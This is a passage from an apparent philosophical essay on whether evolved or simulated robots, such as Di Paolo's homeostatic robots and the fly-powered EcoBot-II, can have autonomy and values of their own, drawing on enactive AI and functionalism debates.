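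Di Paolo and Iizuka do not call the agent autonomous, even though its goal now depends both on its inner state and on when and where the shape appears, which is roughly what one would expect of an agent that makes its own decisions. They object because the circuit could sit in another room and send its signal by remote control without changing the agent's behaviour. A module has replaced the human operator, but the rest of the network still only follows the signal it receives. They make the same criticism of value systems.

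The objection is stronger if it concerns dependence rather than distance alone. If a surgeon replaced the nerve fibres between two parts of a brain with a radio link, that alone would not turn one part into the other's operator. Di Paolo and Iizuka define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The two-neuron circuit doesn't depend on the network it sends signals to, and would keep oscillating if somebody cut the connection. The two form a single agent only because the designers counted them as one. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy depends on how a system is organised, and is not a function that designers can add to it.

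### Models and instances

Di Paolo and Iizuka did not think that their preference robot was autonomous either, although no module chose its goals. They could still learn from both agents because they treated them as models of autonomy rather than instances of it. A model can leave out most of what makes a system autonomous, as long as it helps to explain the rest.

A computer model can show that an idea is consistent even though nothing in the model is alive. Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, give the example of the Baldwin effect, the idea that what animals learn can influence how their species evolves. Biologists suspected that it relied on the discredited belief that offspring inherit what their parents have learned. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan produced a computer model in which the effect occurred without any such inheritance.

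Models can also show that an assumption is false. The capricious agent issues its own instructions but is not autonomous, which shows that issuing one's own instructions is not enough for autonomy. Models can also suggest hypotheses, such as that animals alternate between commitment and openness, as the preference robot did.

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) argue in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* that a simulation is like a thought experiment, except that nobody can see in advance how its consequences follow from its premises. The researcher has to run it and then work out why it behaved as it did. The result may be surprising, but it can't confirm the premises. If a designer assumes that a neuron's firing rate can stand in for an essential variable, the simulation will show what follows from that assumption, not whether it is true. A paper can therefore be right about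 how a value could arise in a robot even if the robot it describes has no values.

### What an observer can know

People readily attribute purposes to machines, often wrongly. Rohde and Stewart ask whether scientists can do better and distinguish genuine autonomy from autonomy that people merely ascribe to a system. They doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line, because every judgement is made by an observer.

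Maturana and Varela imagine a submarine pilot who has spent his whole life on board and steers through a reef by reading meters and pulling levers. Somebody watching from the shore sees him avoid the rocks, but the pilot has no idea what a rock or a reef is. A biologist who says that a bacterium seeks food, or anyone who says that a robot likes light, is describing it from the outside, like the person on the shore.

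Rohde and Stewart hold that some such judgements are better than others. They propose *fortified* ascription, in which the observer backs up a first impression with a serious hypothesis about the mechanism behind the behaviour. For example, someone who sees only the capricious agent's movements may think that it has made up its mind, but will probably withdraw that judgement after learning about the two-neuron circuit.

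Knowing a robot's mechanism makes it easier to refute the claim that a value is the robot's own than to establish it, because someone still has to decide which mechanisms count. *Living systems* raises this problem for the enactive approach, the school of cognitive science Di Paolo belongs to, which traces the mind back to the self-maintenance of living things. The paper accepts that organisms and their surroundings continually shape each other, but denies that this justifies the enactivists' talk of purposes. Two biologists could agree on every reaction in a bacterium and still disagree about whether the bacterium has purposes.

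### Two design principles

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) propose two principles for building a robot with a perspective of its own. The robot must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a *viability constraint*, a limit on the conditions under which it can continue.

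The first principle draws on Jonas's contrast between a machine, which still exists when it is switched off, and an organism, which must stay active to exist. On this view, a designer should set up conditions in which an agent forms and maintains itself, instead of building the agent. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. This requirement seems to rule out evolutionary robotics as well as design by hand, since an evolutionary algorithm needs candidates to score, and a designer has to specify at least roughly what those are.

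The second principle is easier to satisfy if the limit can come from outside. Froese and Ziemke think Di Paolo's robots with homeostatic neurons satisfy it in this weak sense. But they call the link between inner stability and competent behaviour in these robots "largely arbitrary". They think better selection can make it rarer for a robot to stay stable while behaving incompetently, but can never rule this out.

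A partly separate regulator is not a defect in itself, however. Froese and Ziemke report Barandiaran and Moreno's argument that an organism can detect and correct a dangerous trend in its metabolism only if the mechanism that does so is partly independent of that metabolism, as an animal's nervous system is. The first principle therefore can't require every part of a robot to produce every other part.

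The wording "at some level of description" causes more trouble. Froese and Ziemke included it because a system that doesn't look self-maintaining under one description may look so under another. But it also lets someone who wants a system to qualify keep changing the description until it does. Froese and Ziemke admit that they have no method yet for recognising a self-generated identity in a robot's dynamics. For molecules there are rough guidelines, and researchers can at least look for a membrane.

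### Questions to ask of a model

Someone reading about a particular robot can make progress without settling these problems, by asking more modest questions:

- Who set the bounds?
- Does failure damage the system?
- Could the designer reverse the link between inner state and behaviour at will?
- How many agents did the researchers analyse?
- Was there a physical robot?

A designer who leaves the details to artificial evolution may still have to intervene, and Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a case where more intervention produced a more sophisticated robot. Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey wanted a robot to learn where an invisible goal was from the position of a light, which was next to the goal in half the trials and far from it in the other half. When the fitness function counted only how often robots found the goal, no learning evolved. The robots always searched in the same direction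 and were right half the time. The light was no guide on average, so selection favoured robots that ignored it. Learning appeared only after the researchers rewarded robots for approaching the light in the early generations and then withdrew that reward.

A more useful question is therefore what would have to change to move a bound. A programmer can move a neuron's homeostatic region by changing two numbers and nothing else. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, the reaction determines the minimum amount of catalyst the cell needs to survive, so moving that bound requires changing the chemistry. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the equation, so they still had a part in setting the bound, though a smaller one than the programmer's.

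Froese and Ziemke discuss an example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, in which a robot moves about on a table and counts as viable only if it neither stands still nor falls off the edge. They point out that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as failure, although it would make no difference to the robot. Standing still would make no difference to it either. Of the three failures, only falling would damage the robot. But a fall would also break a vase, so damage alone does not give a thing values. The damage must also affect the processes that were keeping the system within its limits.

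Froese and Ziemke point out that ordinary homeostasis protects the essential variables but not the mechanism that regulates them. A system that regulated its own organisation would protect that mechanism too. One could test for this by damaging the mechanism and seeing whether the rest of the system restores it. The battery robot would presumably fail, since nothing in it can rebuild the rule that changes its curves.

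That robot also shows how easily a designer can reverse a value. Di Paolo could have written the charging equation so that darkness filled the battery and light drained it. The same random search would then have kept any curves that made the robot stay in the dark. A biologist might be able to rewire a bacterium so that it swam away from sugar, but the bacterium would starve. Making sugar bad for the bacterium would mean replacing much of its metabolism, whereas Di Paolo could have made light bad for the robot by changing one equation.

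How many agents researchers need to analyse depends on what they claim. One agent is enough to show that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens, especially if the researchers picked the best one. If evolution runs once and produces a robot with a certain property, the true success rate could be as low as 5 per cent, because even at that rate one run in twenty would succeed. By the same standard, ten successes in ten runs would rule out any rate below about 74 per cent. Iizuka and Di Paolo studied one preference robot in depth, which suits a claim about possibility.

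A physical robot uses energy when it moves, whether or not its builders planned for that. In a simulation, a shortage exists only if somebody has written it in, and the bacteria in the 2010 model of metabolism-based chemotaxis could swim without using any energy. But being physical is not enough to make some states bad for a machine, since Ashby's homeostat was physical and no position of its magnets was bad for it.

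### The questions applied to a robot that eats flies

EcoBot-II, the robot that ran on bacteria and dead flies, seems at first to have a value of its own, because flies appear to be good for it in the way that grass is good for a cow.

Some of the robot's limits did not come from its builders. The bacteria in its fuel cells need food, and its motors need a certain amount of energy to turn. Froese and Ziemke nevertheless judge that the requirement to get food for energy comes from outside the robot, because in a real metabolism the organism's own activity creates that requirement. This seems right for the robot, which needs bacteria only because its builders gave it fuel cells instead of an ordinary battery. It does not seem right for the bacteria, since their need for food follows from what they are.

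Running out of flies does not damage EcoBot-II itself. Froese and Ziemke say that without power, a robot that recharges from a wall socket merely rests until somebody recharges it. They consider EcoBot-II only slightly more precarious, because its bacteria can die. Its builders regarded it as a symbiosis between microbes and a robot and did not claim that the robot produced itself.

The hardest test for EcoBot-II is reversing the link between light and movement. The robot moved towards light, but its energy came from flies that its builders fed it. If they had swapped its sensors so that it moved away from light, it would have received the same flies and produced the same current. Its metabolism determined whether and how often it could move, but did not make one direction better than another. Di Paolo's simulated battery robot does better on this test because it lost charge when it stopped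 finding lamps.

There was only one EcoBot-II, but one is enough to show that flies can power a robot. Because it was a physical robot, its shortage of energy was real rather than simulated, which counts strongly in its favour.

The robot's builders eventually wanted it to recharge only through its dealings with its surroundings and to do more work than its initial store of energy allowed. Froese and Ziemke imagine that the builders succeed. Foraging would then keep the bacteria alive and the bacteria would power the foraging, so neither could continue without the other. Froese and Ziemke suggest connecting the bacteria more closely to the robot's controller, so that the state of each affects the other. Swapping such a robot's sensors could starve it, as rewiring would starve the bacterium that fled from sugar.

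Even then, Froese and Ziemke would not call the robot autonomous. The self-maintaining system would be the cycle of foraging and digestion, which runs through the robot, the microbes and the places where the flies are. If finding flies mattered to anything, it would matter to this cycle. The robot's frame and wheels would take part in the cycle but would not depend on it, so it would be misleading to call any values involved "the robot's values".

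### If evolution set our bounds too

Many of these objections to robots seem to apply equally to people. Nobody chooses to need a body temperature near 37 °C or to find sugar sweet. Evolution settled both, and natural selection is no more directed at an animal's own good than a fitness function is at a robot's. If a standard that comes from outside can't be one's own, then people have no values of their own either. If it can, the fact that a designer set a robot's bounds doesn't show that the robot's values belong to the designer.

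This reply fits well with *functionalism*. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes functionalism about consciousness as the view that what matters is a system's functional or computational properties, not the material that realises them. A functionalist can say the same about needs. On this view, a system needs energy if low energy threatens its other processes and prompts behaviour that restores the supply, whether the energy is glucose, battery charge or a number in a program.

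A simulated calculator really does add, as a participant in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out, although a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. Regulation looks more like adding than like rain, which weakens the usual objection that a simulation is not the real thing. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a device that measures their glucose and calculates how much insulin to pump. The program regulates real blood sugar even though no pancreatic cell does the calculation. If a program can replace one of the body's regulators and leave the patient's needs intact, a functionalist can ask how many more it would have to replace before those needs disappeared.

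The reply is especially awkward for the theory of autopoiesis and its successors, because they define living things by their organisation, not their material. If a system is alive because its processes sustain one another, a simulation that reproduces all of these dependencies would seem to be alive too. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that enactive researchers disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

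Those who take the organism as their model can accept the point about evolution and still see a difference in what holds the bounds in place now. If an animal gets too hot, its proteins lose their shape, whether or not anything compares its temperature with a stored limit. A simulated neuron's homeostatic region exists only because a program compares the firing rate with two stored numbers. Froese and Ziemke add that natural selection works on organisms that already maintain themselves, whereas artificial evolution works on candidates that a designer has specified.

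This answer implies that a manufactured robot would pass if its limits followed from how it was made and it had to work to stay within them. Supporters of the answer should accept this. Di Paolo and Iizuka do, and they see no contradiction in building an autonomous system, provided the designer creates the right conditions and lets the system form itself.

The insulin pump also suggests an answer to the point about simulated regulators. Its program regulates blood sugar, but this benefits the patient and not the pump. To have a need, a regulator must depend on what it regulates. When a simulated cell runs out of catalyst, the computer keeps calculating that the amount is zero and uses as much electricity as before, because the simulated food never affected its power supply.

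A functionalist will say that the simulated cell is a pattern the computer produces, not the computer itself, and that this pattern does end when the catalyst runs out. Jonas and his successors also identify the organism with a form that outlasts its matter. One can answer that a programmer could delete the decay term and the pattern would then persist without food, whereas nobody can exempt a real cell from decay. But while the decay term is in force, the pattern depends on food as strictly as the equations specify, and the possibility of changing them doesn't remove that dependence. Neither side has a decisive argument, and Froese and Ziemke admit that their claim about the source of meaning doesn't follow by logical necessity. They ask readers to judge it by how well it makes sense of the rest of their theory.

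### Whether the need has to be physical

A recent debate about conscious machines is also partly about whether a computed version of a bodily process can do what the process itself does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which depends on our nature as living organisms. Roboticists use "value" in a sense that doesn't require consciousness, so his argument could hold for consciousness but not for value.

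*Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) gives arguments for and against the view that consciousness requires biology. Homeostasis and metabolism are physical processes that continuously change an organism's state, and simulated variables are not physically identical to them, so a simulation might leave out something important. But a physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary, since a different process may perform a similar function. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, sympathises with Seth's approach but thinks most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, goes further, arguing that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness.

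These criticisms count against requiring biological material, but less strongly against requiring that a system actually maintain itself. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. In *From chemistry to cognition*, Stibel (2026) argues that a conscious machine would have to maintain itself and settle competing demands "under real constraint", and that greater cognitive sophistication will not make a machine conscious. Applied to needs, this condition would exclude a robot whose hunger is a stored number with no effect on its power, but it would not exclude a robot just because it is made of metal.

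Some cases would remain undecided. Suppose a program had to earn the money for its computer's electricity. If it failed, the calculations by which it regulated itself would stop, and changing a line of its code could not remove its dependence on power. But it still wouldn't make or repair the chips it ran on, so it would be in much the same position as an EcoBot that caught its own flies.
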